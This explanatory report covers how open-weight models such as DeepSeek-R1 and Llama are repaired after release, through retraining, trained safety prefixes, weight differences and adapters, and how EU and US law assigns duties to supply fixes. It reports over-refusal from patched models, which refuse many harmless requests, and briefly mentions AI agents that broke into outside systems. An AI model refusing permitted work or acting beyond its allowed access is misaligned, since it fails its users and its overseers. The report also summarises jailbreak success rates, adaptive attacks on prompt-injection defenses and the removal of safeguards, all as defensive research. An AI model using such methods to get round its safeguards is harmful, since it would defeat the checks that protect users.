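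DeepSeek's later models still have security problems. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts, depending on the subject (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked without changes. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, appeared to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI tested, including V4-Pro.

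### Downloads and upkeep

R1 1776 was by far the more downloaded of the two American versions, with 57,030 Hugging Face downloads in a month in late 2025, compared with 284 for Microsoft's model at about the same time. Microsoft's version did better in Microsoft's own tests, but Perplexity's had come out first and attracted wide press coverage. Other people had also made 11 fine-tuned and 12 quantised versions of R1 1776.

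Few people could run R1 1776 on their own machines, because the published version uses two bytes for each weight and takes up about 1.3 terabytes. DeepSeek-R1-Safe needs at least eight of Huawei's AI servers. Only RealSafe's models are small enough for ordinary users, and the smaller ones have the worst problem with needless refusals.

The share of R1's users who moved to a modified version is harder to determine, because CAISI gives the original's downloads only in comparison with other models. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its first month. Hugging Face listed 285 fine-tuned versions of R1, including R1 1776, so a user looking for a repair had many versions to choose from.

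None of the four projects appears to have carried its changes over to R1-0528. Microsoft's catalogue still listed its model as version 1 in March 2026. On Hugging Face, Microsoft had edited the model card and linked to a summary of the training data, which improved the documentation but did not repair the model. According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, none of the hosting companies to which the service passes requests has offered the model since 12 December 2025. By June 2026 the public record for DeepSeek-R1-Safe showed one change since its upload, an update to web addresses in the documentation. Zhang and colleagues called their models an "initial version" and suggested extending the training data, but they too had started from the January 2025 release.

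The makers had little reason to continue, since each had shown that its repair was possible and stronger models soon became available. But anyone who had adopted one of these versions was left with a model whose reasoning ability dated from January 2025, along with any new faults the repair had introduced.

### Why nobody could build a 93u+m for R1

Dekker could copy Rader's security fix into KornShell without Rader's change to `cd`, because the two changes were in separate pieces of code. Perplexity's training changed R1's political answers and, by Microsoft's account, also made it worse at mathematics in Chinese. Nobody could identify the weights responsible for the damage and leave them out. Microsoft trained its version from the original R1, so it avoided this damage but had to correct the political answers again.

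Comparing the two versions' files wouldn't have helped much, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. People can sometimes add the difference between two models' weights to a third model, but only if all three have the same structure. RealSafe's changes to a 32-billion-weight model therefore can't be transferred to the full R1 this way.

The training data is easier to reuse. The RealSafe project used the same 15,000 examples on five models, which is the closest any of these projects came to applying one patch to several versions. All five became harder to jailbreak, but the share of harmless requests they refused ranged from 18.8% to 88.8%. Five test cases gave good reason to think that May's adaptation of Rader's fix for Debian's old KornShell worked as intended. But the same training data can have very different side effects on different models, so a maintainer would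 have to test every version thoroughly.

A shared set of tests would make that easier. In the KornShell dispute, jghub proposed recording which of three versions had each bug, and Microsoft similarly ran the same tests on R1, R1 1776 and its own model. Someone could run shared tests on all the modified versions and DeepSeek's updates, and publish separate results for weapons, crime, politics and needless refusals. The tests would not settle which political answers are correct, but users could see how each version behaves before choosing one.

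KornShell's two camps argued bitterly, but both wanted old scripts to keep working, so one fork could eventually satisfy most of them. Perplexity and Huawei, by contrast, wanted DeepSeek-R1 to give opposite answers to some of the same political questions. DeepSeek, as a Chinese company, could hardly have accepted Perplexity's change into the official version. Separate versions therefore make more sense than a common one for political content. But most of the organisations modifying the model wanted it to respond in the same way to requests such as help with making weapons, and a shared fix would have saved duplicated work.

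DeepSeek's filter is the part of the system most like ordinary code, because its standards are written in readable sentences that the company tells operators they can change to suit their needs. One operator could delete the rule about local policies, and another could make it stricter. But the filter can only block what the model produces, so it could do some of what Huawei wanted and none of what Perplexity wanted. Getting R1 to answer a question it refuses requires changing the model or finding a prompt that gets past the refusal.

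## Safety policy patches: sending a fix as a small file

The organisations that modified DeepSeek-R1 retrained it and published complete new models. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) propose a much smaller fix. Their method leaves the weights unchanged and adds a short series of trained numbers, which the operator's software places in front of everything the model reads. They call this a safety policy patch and compare it to the patches that software companies release between major versions. In their tests, it sharply reduced toxic and dangerous answers from older models. But a second patch undid much of the first one's effect, and they tested each patch only on the model they had trained it for.

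### How 50 vectors can change a model's answers

A language model first replaces each token of its input with a vector, a list of numbers it looks up in a table. In Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, each vector has 4,096 numbers. An operator who writes "Generate safe responses" at the start of the input adds a few vectors from that table. A policy patch instead adds 50 vectors produced by training, which need not correspond to any words.

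Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, used a similar method against a different fault. To compare the trained vectors with those of ordinary words, they added up the absolute values of the 4,096 numbers in each vector. The average total was 34 for Llama 3.1's own tokens and 4,332 for the trained ones, so a written instruction could hardly have produced the same input.

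The patch for Llama-2-7B has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, about 0.003% as many as the model's weights. At two bytes per number, it takes roughly 0.4 MB, while the weights take about 13 GB. Arif and colleagues' file is larger, at 4.71 MB, but they calculate that it would download in under a second on a connection that needs 19 minutes for the whole model.

### Training the patch

To train a patch, a developer needs a second, safer model to supply examples. This reference model can be a newer version of the old model or another company's model, because the method uses only its answers. The old model's weights stay frozen, so training changes only the 204,800 numbers in the patch.

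Ideally, the patched model would give each possible next token the same probability as the reference model does. Arif and colleagues express the remaining gap as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

`KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) × log( p(w) / q(w) )`

Here p(w) is the probability the reference model gives to token w, q(w) is the probability the patched model gives to it, and the sum covers every token. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a dangerous answer. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the old model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, so the divergence is about 1.15. If the patch changes the old model's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04. It would be zero if the two models agreed exactly. The ideal patch minimizes the average divergence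 over many prompts.

Calculating this requires the full list of probabilities from both models, which many hosted services don't provide, so Arif and colleagues approximate it in two stages.

In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the 50 vectors start as copies of the vectors for a short safety instruction. The reference model answers a set of prompts. Training then adjusts the patch to make the old model more likely to produce those answers, token by token.

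The second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the reference model and an unsafe one from the old model. For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity:

`−log σ( β × [ log( P(safe) / P₀(safe) ) − log( P(unsafe) / P₀(unsafe) ) ] )`

P is the probability that the patched model gives to an answer, and P₀ is the probability without the patch. The expression in square brackets grows as the patch raises the probability of the safe answer relative to the unsafe one. The function σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and β, usually 0.1 here, sets how strongly the preference counts. The researchers discarded pairs in which the "safe" answer was still bad or only slightly better than the other. For toxicity, which they scored from 0 to 1, the safe answer had to score no more than 0.5, and the two scores had to differ by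 more than 0.3.

Each stage makes up for a weakness in the other. The first stage alone left the model writing fluently but nearly as toxic as before, and the second alone made it less toxic but spoiled its writing.

Training the Llama-2 patch took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours of processor time. Arif and colleagues report that the reference model, which other researchers had made by retraining Llama-2, took 24,576 examples and about 96 hours. The patch saves this work only if somebody has already made a suitable reference model, but that model can come from a different family. When the researchers trained the Llama-2 patch using a safer version of Aya-23, a multilingual model from the company Cohere, the patched Llama-2 was less toxic than when they used Llama-2's own safer version. Volunteers could therefore patch an abandoned model even if its developer had never made a safer version.

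### Results on toxicity, gender bias and harmful requests

To measure toxicity, the researchers used 120 text openings from the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts, the collection that Vijil used on WizardLM-2. Each model continued each opening five times, and an automatic scorer rated the continuations. The table shows the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation, along with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects.

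| Model | Unpatched | With a written safety instruction | Patched | Reference model | MMLU before and after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 83.1% | 18.3% | 26.7% | 45.7%, 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 17.5% | 66.0%, 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 90.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% | 49.4%, 44.0% |

The written instruction hardly helped, while the patch worked about as well as switching to the reference model. Aya-23 had the largest fall in toxicity but also lost more than five points on general knowledge. All three models wrote less fluently, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when another model is worse at predicting the text. Perplexity rose from 8.2 to 13.9 for Llama-3 and by smaller amounts for the others.

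The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. In other tests in the same paper, with 25 continuations per opening, patched Llama-2 produced toxic text for 12.5% of openings in one case and 43% in another. The 12.5% is hard to reconcile with the table's 18.3%, because more attempts should lead to toxic text for more openings. All three figures are far below the unpatched rate.

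The gender bias test used prompts about people and their work, on Llama-2-7B and two sizes of Vicuna, a chat model built from Llama. The share of generated sentences containing a gendered word such as "he" or "her" fell from about 30% to 1% or less on all three models, and the written instruction again made almost no difference. The test also measured the gap between the probabilities that the model gave to male and female words, whether or not it used them. This gap fell from 0.64 to 0.26 for the smaller Vicuna but only from 0.45 to 0.43 for the larger one. The larger model had evidently stopped writing gendered words, while its probabilities still favored one gender almost as much as before.

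Two sample answers also suggest that the patch sometimes works by making the model ignore the prompt. When asked to continue a sentence about a friend who likes grey, patched Vicuna described someone "very social and outgoing" who enjoys travel. It gave almost the same description of a friend who likes collecting things. A stock description without pronouns gets a perfect score on the first measure, even if it is unrelated to the prompt.

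To test the patch on harmful requests, the researchers used quantised copies of Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B that they had first trained to comply too readily. Without a patch, the models gave unsafe answers to 68–70% of 320 HarmBench requests. A written instruction lowered this to between 28% and 57%, and the patch lowered it to zero. The patch also blocked every attempt in a test of three kinds of jailbreak, which had always worked on the unpatched models.

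A model that refused everything would get the same perfect score. Arif and colleagues report no test of harmless requests that sound risky, which the RealSafe versions of DeepSeek-R1 handled badly. The researchers measured general knowledge for the toxicity patches but not for this one. The patched models' perplexity also matched the reference models' to four decimal places, which would be odd unless both were giving the same stock refusals.

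### Tests on newer models

All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so they were already old when the paper came out. Later and related experiments provide some of the missing evidence.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on four models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They wanted to fix prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. They trained five vectors for each model, which took an hour on four processors. On the largest test, with more than 31,000 examples, the share of successful attacks fell from 16–37% to an average of 0.24%. The models' ordinary answers remained about as good as before.

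Their results were much weaker against an attacker who knew the trained vectors and ran an automated search for wording that defeated them. Those attacks succeeded 95% of the time without the vectors and 49% with them. Anyone can obtain the vectors if the developer publishes them, so this is the more realistic test for an open-weight model. Arif and colleagues also tried a simplified attack of this type.

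In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested small fixes on models from 2026, mainly Qwen3.5-4B. One of their fixes was a LoRA, the kind of small add-on that Stable Diffusion users make for image models. They had Claude write about 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave. A matching set was based on a handbook about careful work that contained no ethical guidance. They trained one LoRA on each set and subtracted the second from the first to remove changes that came only from the style of the examples.

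The file contains about 426,000 numbers. One jailbreak builds up to a dangerous request over several messages, and the file cut its success rate from 99% to between 65% and 83%, depending on the training run. The file also made Qwen refuse more harmless requests and lowered its score on a coding test from 46% to about 25%. The fix protected the model better than a written instruction did, but it fell far short of the perfect scores that Arif and colleagues reported on older models.

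### Adding a weight difference to a derivative

A developer who has already retrained a model can send out the change in its weights instead of a prefix. Someone with a derivative of the original model then adds that change to the derivative's own weights:

`W_new = W_derivative + λ(W_fixed − W_base)`

Suppose the developer's fix raised one weight in the base model from 0.50 to 0.53, and the same weight is 0.61 in a company's derivative. If λ is 1, the company adds the full difference of 0.03 and gets 0.64, and if λ is 0.5, it adds half and gets 0.625. The company does the same for every weight. This requires no training, so the model can keep what it learned from the company's documents.

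The two models must have a similar training history as well as the same structure. Two models trained separately from random starting weights can behave alike but use the same weight for unrelated purposes, so a change that helps one may damage the other. A derivative starts from the base model's weights and usually stays fairly close to them, so a change is more likely to have the same effect on both.

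In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) calculated how the weights changed when Meta turned the plain Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights into a chat model, then added that change to the plain Llama 3 model of the same size. They call this backporting, after the software practice. The plain Llama 3 model's score on a school mathematics test rose from 55.6% to 82.8%, slightly above the 81.1% of Meta's Llama 3 chat model.

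They then tested how close the two models have to be, using five copies of the model OLMo 2 that its developers had saved at different points in one training run. They trained each copy on mathematics problems and added the resulting change to the others. The change from the fourth copy raised the fifth copy's score from 65.5% to 77.1%, which was better than training the fifth copy directly. The change from the first copy reduced the fifth copy's score to 19.6%. Backporting to early copies did not work either. The third copy's score went from 24.4% to 24.0% when it received the fifth copy's change.

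All five copies came from the same training run, so shared ancestry alone was not enough. Lin and colleagues conclude that the method works best when performance doesn't collapse as one model's weights are gradually blended into the other's. They measured ability, though, so a developer can't assume that refusals carry over equally well.

### One safety fix for many derivatives

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) is the most direct test of a shared safety fix. The researchers took public models from Hugging Face that other people had made for purposes such as coding and cybersecurity. They tried to repair with a single fix eight relatives of Meta's small Llama 3.2 chat model, nearly all of them derived from it.

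One method they tested, RESTA, uses the formula above. Its base is a deliberately unsafe copy of Meta's chat model, so the difference between the chat model and the copy represents safety training. Han and Takahashi added half of that difference to each model.

Their own method makes a smaller change. They ran Meta's chat model on harmful and harmless prompts, recorded its internal activations, and calculated the average difference between the two groups in each layer. The fix strengthens that pattern by a fifth wherever it occurs. An operator can load the fix as a small add-on and remove it later.

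In the table, higher scores are better, and the last three rows are averages for the eight models.

| | Resists harmful requests | Resists requests for help with hacking | Answers harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Unrepaired relatives | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With Han and Takahashi's fix | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

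Both fixes restored the safety that the derivatives had lost on ordinary harmful requests. They didn't restore the lost ability, and weren't meant to. Han and Takahashi's fix made three of the eight models worse overall, and the average doesn't show which ones. On derivatives of a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, the fix raised resistance to harmful requests by 5.6 points but lowered the score for answering harmless ones by 7.6.

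The scores are also uncertain. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22% of the answers. Using a single judge could turn the average safety gain into a loss. The general ability test was too hard for such small models, so its results show little.

Other researchers adjust the fix for each derivative. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a reusable add-on whose strength in each layer must be set separately for every model. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that briefly retraining a damaged model on a single safe example can restore its safety. Both methods may work better than one fix for all derivatives, but someone has to apply them to each derivative, and its developers may no longer maintain it.

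### How long a fix lasts

Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a safety fix in the weights. After Lowet and Kurzeja trained Qwen3.5-4B only on examples from their handbook about careful work, one jailbreak's success rate rose from 56% to more than 90%. But fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. The four Qwen3-1.7B derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested resisted harmful requests about as well, on average, as the original, though they were much more likely to refuse harmless ones.

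Later fine-tuning can't alter a prefix, which is stored in a separate file, but it can change how the model responds to the prefix. Arif and colleagues did not test this, and the closest evidence comes from other kinds of fix and other tasks. Lowet and Kurzeja found that add-ons trained on unfinished models still worked on the finished chat versions, which the developers had trained extensively in the meantime. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found that trained vectors kept some of their effect when moved to another version of a model, though the tasks involved recognising objects in images. An operator who fine-tunes a patched model would be wise to reapply the patch and test it again.

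Quantisation raises a similar problem. Arif and colleagues showed that a prefix can work on a quantised model by training and testing their patches for harmful requests on such models. They didn't train a patch on the full model and then apply it to a quantised one, but a volunteer who has only the compressed file would need a patch that transfers this way. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found that quantisation changes refusals in different directions. After quantisation, one Qwen model refused fewer harmless requests, while a Llama model refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. A patch adjusted to the original model could therefore be too weak on one quantised copy and too strict on another.

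A prefix might also weaken during a long conversation. Lowet and Kurzeja put passages from old books between a written safety instruction and an attack. The further apart the two were, the less the instruction helped, until the model did worse than with no instruction. Their add-ons, which act on every token, kept working. A trained prefix also sits at the beginning of the input, so it may fade too, although its vectors are much stronger than those of ordinary words. The harmful-request patches were trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, a few paragraphs.

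### Why patches interfere with each other

A program's owner can normally install one security patch after another. If two patches change the same lines, the merging software usually reports a conflict. Arif and colleagues' experiments give little support for their claim that policy patches are composable.

The researchers tried three ways of combining a toxicity patch and a gender bias patch for Llama-2. The first averaged the numbers in the two patches. The second kept the toxicity patch and trained a bias patch to go with it. The third trained one patch on toxicity and then on bias, mixing some toxicity examples into the bias training to preserve the effect of the earlier training.

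| Patch | Openings that led to toxic text | Sentences with gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% |
| Toxicity only | 43% | 70% |
| Bias only | 0% | 1% |
| Average of the two | 100% | 60% |
| Bias patch added to toxicity patch | 83% | 15% |
| One patch trained on both in turn | 58% | 3% |

The bias patch seems to have fixed both bias and toxicity, but the researchers dismiss its toxicity result because the quality of the model's writing collapsed. Averaging the patches removed nearly all the benefit. Training one patch on both problems worked best, though it still lost some of the protection against toxicity.

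Trying to fix a third fault made this worse. When the researchers also trained the combined patch to refuse harmful requests, the model handled 94% of them safely, but the share of openings that led to toxic text rose to 85%. With three separate patches used together, the model handled 100% of harmful requests safely, but 93% of openings led to toxic text.

Dekker and his colleagues could make roughly a thousand fixes to KornShell, and a new fix seldom affected the others. A company using policy patches would have to train a new combined patch for each fault, repeat all its earlier tests, and decide how much of an old fix to give up for a new one. Conflicts between patches produce no warning, so the company would find them only through those tests.

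The comparison with software is fairer in other respects. A policy patch is small, it leaves the original intact, and the operator can remove it if it causes trouble. But its 204,800 numbers are as unreadable as a model's weights, so users have to trust whoever made it.

### Announcing and installing a patch

Arif and colleagues describe a vendor that learns of a fault from its customers and sends them the patch. That suits a company with a list of customers, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such list and could only post the patch on the model's page. The small file makes a patch quick to download, but Arch Linux's users went without KornShell's fixes for years for reasons other than download speed.

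Small size also matters less than the comparison with a full model suggests. For toxicity, Arif and colleagues compared their prefix with a LoRA of 40 million numbers, which at 16 bits would be about 80 MB, and most operators could easily download that too. The LoRA reduced toxicity by 73% and the prefix by 69%. The prefix's practical advantage was speed, since it slowed the model by 2.5%, compared with 24% for the LoRA.

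The software that runs the model also has to accept a prefix, but many programs and online services take only text. Chen and colleagues solve this by adding their vectors to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, which the software can insert like any others. The patch also needs a label that identifies its model. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a patch made for one might load in the other without an error, although the same numbers represent different things in each model. Patch developers could prevent this by having the software check the label, much as llama.cpp checks the label in a Llama 3 file.

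Han and Takahashi warn that people could misuse a patch like theirs to weaken a model's refusals, so they plan to release the files in stages after a review. That would make misuse harder but also delay the fix for the operators who need it.

The operator can leave out any of these patches. Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a business can use the protection when its model reads strangers' emails and skip it when the model reads only the company's own files. Prompt injection harms the operator, so the operator has a reason to use the patch when it's needed. But someone who wants help with a crime will skip a patch against harmful requests. Building the protection into the weights doesn't guarantee that it will stay there either. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researchers there and at the non-profit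 group FAR.AI found that the safeguards in all 21 open-weight models they tested could be removed.

Hosting companies can make a patch compulsory for their customers, and Lowet and Kurzeja designed their add-ons for this use. A company can also apply the patch more strongly to customers who keep trying to jailbreak the model and more weakly to everyone else, so that most people don't get the extra refusals.

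## Who must supply fixes under European and American rules

Developers who can fix a fault are often not required to. AT&T could leave KornShell unmaintained, and Meta supplies Llama without a warranty. Under new EU rules, makers of commercial software will have to repair security flaws for years after a sale. The EU's separate AI law regulates developers of general-purpose models, but it sets no period during which they must keep correcting weights that people have downloaded. The United States relies mainly on state disclosure laws and a voluntary federal review of new models.

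### What software makers owe their users

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. According to the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*, it came into force in December 2024, its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. A company that breaks the main requirements can face a fine of €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

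Article 13 requires a manufacturer to set a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. During that period the manufacturer must normally supply free security updates, and each must stay available for at least ten years. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends, but Llama's users have no such date. A manufacturer that is closing down must warn the authorities and, as far as it can, its users.

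Manufacturers need not patch every flaw. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), non-binding guidance written by its staff, give the example of a router that contains a faulty library but never uses the faulty part. The maker may record the flaw and wait until the next regular release to fix it. If a very serious flaw has no adequate remedy, the maker may have to withdraw or recall the product, but the Commission's staff expect this to be exceptional.

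Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also deliver security updates separately from new features, so that users can get a fix without accepting a new feature. Users of ksh2020 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 complained that they couldn't do this. The rule allows for fixes that unavoidably change behaviour, such as a safer PDF reader that rejects some files the old one opened. A retrained model would probably always need this exception, since its developer can't confine the change to one kind of answer.

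A manufacturer may stop patching an older version if its users can move to the newest one without paying for it or for changes to their hardware or software. If this rule applied to models, Meta could not have satisfied it by referring people who run an 8-billion-weight Llama at home to Llama 4, which needs a much larger machine.

Article 14 covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The manufacturer must send an early warning to a national security team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning of the attack, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. It must also tell affected users what they can do. If it fails to tell them in time, the national team may do so. These reporting duties also apply to products already on the market, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the software company noze.

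The Commission's staff state that a manufacturer is not responsible under the Act if the user does not install a security update. Consumer products should normally install these updates automatically, with a way to opt out, but this doesn't apply to products for professional networks where an automatic update could interrupt work. Many KornShell scripts run on such networks.

### What this means for KornShell

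The Act applies only to software supplied as part of a commercial activity. Charging for the program counts, and so does giving it away to make money from another service. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance the Commission adopted on 27 July 2026, explains that responsibility lies with whoever publishes the software and controls its releases. An individual who offers a free version is outside the Act. A donation link does not change that, even if donations exceed costs, unless users effectively have to donate to get the program.

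Dekker and the other 93u+m volunteers give their work away, so on this reading they aren't required to supply updates. Hosting the code doesn't alone make GitHub responsible either.

Article 24 creates lighter duties for open-source stewards. These are companies, foundations and other legal persons that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it viable. According to noze, a steward must have a documented security policy, handle reports of flaws and cooperate with the authorities, but it does not face administrative fines. A foundation that took over 93u+m would probably become a steward. AT&T probably isn't one, because it hosts the old code but does nothing to keep the program viable.

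The main duties therefore fall on companies that sell products containing KornShell, such as Red Hat. If such a company finds a flaw in a component, it must fix its own product, tell whoever maintains the component and share any code it wrote for the fix. If nobody maintains the component, the company has to disable the faulty function, replace the component or write a patch itself. If the Act had applied when CVE-2019-14868 became known, each vendor would still have had to repair its own copy, because AT&T had no maintainer to do it. But the duty to share fixes makes a fork like 93u+m more useful, because vendors can send their fixes to it.

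Distributions that volunteers run and give away, such as Arch Linux, probably have no such duty. The Act would not have forced Arch to replace its abandoned ksh2020 package. Products that a company put on the market before December 2027 are also exempt from most of the duties unless someone substantially modifies them later.

### Are model weights software?

The Commission has not settled whether weights alone fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act defines software as the part of an electronic system "which consists of computer code". Weights are numbers that code reads, so a developer could argue that they are data. A regulator could answer that the numbers determine what the program does and the program is useless without them. The January 2026 edition of the Commission's FAQs has no entry on AI models. Orrick reports that the July guidance mentions an overlap with the AI Act, and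 that the Commission may publish separate guidance on how the two laws apply together.

The position is clearer for a company that builds a model into a product. *AI in every product*, an article by the law firm CMS, argues that any business selling such a product under its own name is the manufacturer, whether it downloaded the weights or pays to use a hosted model. It would then have to deal with flaws in the model as well as in its own code. Article 12 of the Act supports the view that AI products can be covered, because it sets rules for products that are also high-risk AI systems.

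CMS also treats fine-tuning as a strong sign of "substantial modification", which makes the company that did it responsible as a manufacturer. That could discourage companies from repairing models. But a security update is not a substantial modification under the Act if it lowers the risk and leaves the product's intended purpose unchanged. A company that fine-tuned a model only to make it resist hidden instructions might qualify for this exception. It would need good tests to show that the training had introduced no new danger, and the modified versions of DeepSeek-R1 showed how easily side effects go unnoticed.

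Even if weights count as software, the Act applies only if the developer supplied them commercially. It would usually not cover a university group that publishes a repaired model for free, but it might cover a company that gives away weights to attract customers to a paid service. That company might not qualify for the lighter treatment of open-source software, which requires the source code to be public. Most open-weight developers withhold their training code, and nobody has established what counts as a model's source code under this rule.

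The Act also covers only cybersecurity. If hidden text can make a shopping assistant leak customers' details, the assistant has an ordinary security flaw. But a model that explains how to make a weapon, or draws sexual images of a real person, may be working as its operator wishes. The Act would therefore not require many of the safety fixes that developers have tried on Llama, Stable Diffusion and R1.

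The Act covers software that people download and run, but generally not software that they only use remotely. This makes sense for ordinary programs, because installed copies are the ones that depend on updates. For AI, the same rule would place the strictest update duties on the copies that a developer is least able to change. An open-weight developer would have to create an update system like those that app stores and Linux distributions already have.

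Liability law may give companies a reason to supply fixes where the Cyber Resilience Act does not require them to. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer may have to compensate people for harm caused by missing security updates, even if it was not negligent. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the directive applies fully when a company distributes an open-weight model as part of a commercial offering or builds it into a product that earns money.

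### The AI Act's exemption for open models

The AI Act regulates models directly. Since 2 August 2025, it has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, meaning the companies or people who put them on the market. According to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), publishing a model on Hugging Face is enough to bring it under the Act, because people in the EU can download it.

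Article 53 exempts openly licensed models from some duties. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
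|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Give information to companies building on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Have a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Required | Required |
| Test the model and reduce serious risks | Not required | Required |
| Report serious incidents and possible corrections | Not required | Required |

The exemption in the second row could keep companies that build on open models from learning about faults. Providers of other models must keep information up to date for companies that build on those models, which gives them an obvious way to report a fault. The exemption rests on the assumption that an open model's public documentation is enough, but a company that saved the weights in 2024 may never check that documentation again.

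Not every downloadable model qualifies. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models exclude licences that restrict use once a company has a certain number of users. Llama's licence has such a limit, while R1's does not.

Providers of systemic-risk models must keep assessing and reducing the risks throughout a model's life. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that because developers of open-weight models can hardly monitor downloaded copies, the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users about the risks. Neither the code nor the AI Act sets anything like the five-year support period for software.

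Providers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with these duties. This deadline covers many of the models that people already run, including the original R1 and all four generations of Llama.

Someone who modifies a model can become its provider. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. Perplexity and Microsoft retrained R1 on tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, which almost certainly took a tiny fraction of that, and a policy patch would take even less. The threshold spares volunteers and small companies from a heavy set of rules when they repair a model, but it also leaves nobody with a provider's duties for new faults the repair introduces, such as R1 1776's weaker mathematics in Chinese. If a modifier does exceed the threshold, its duties cover only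 the modification.

### What recalling a model could mean

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The EU had published an amending law on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). That law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the 2 August date.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the Commission's main powers, which are to demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, call for corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101. The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

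On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told a reporter that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These steps concern companies that keep their strongest models on their own computers, where a recall would be technically simple. They give little indication of how the Commission would deal with released weights.

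For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as a measure that aims to stop further supply, and recall as one that aims to get a system returned, taken out of service or disabled. It doesn't define either term separately for models. The word "aims" matters for open weights because a provider could take every reasonable step and still leave many copies running.

For model weights, withdrawal would mean taking down the official files, which did not stop other people from offering WizardLM-2 or Stable Diffusion 1.5. A recall would have to go further. The provider could ask hubs to remove copies and derivatives, ask hosting companies to stop running the model, and publish a replacement and a clear warning. Hosting companies could disable the model for their customers, but someone running a saved copy offline could ignore the recall.

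Article 93 applies to the provider, who may have no legal power over copies held by others if the licence lets anyone redistribute them. The Commission could reasonably judge a provider by the steps it took, since no open-weight developer could comply with a demand to remove every copy.

### State laws and federal policy in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so the law covers releases of weights. Before deploying a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a report on it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Larger developers must publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic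 risks. New York followed with a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

These laws should make it easier to learn what developers tested, but they do not require developers to repair copies that people have downloaded. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies under their control.

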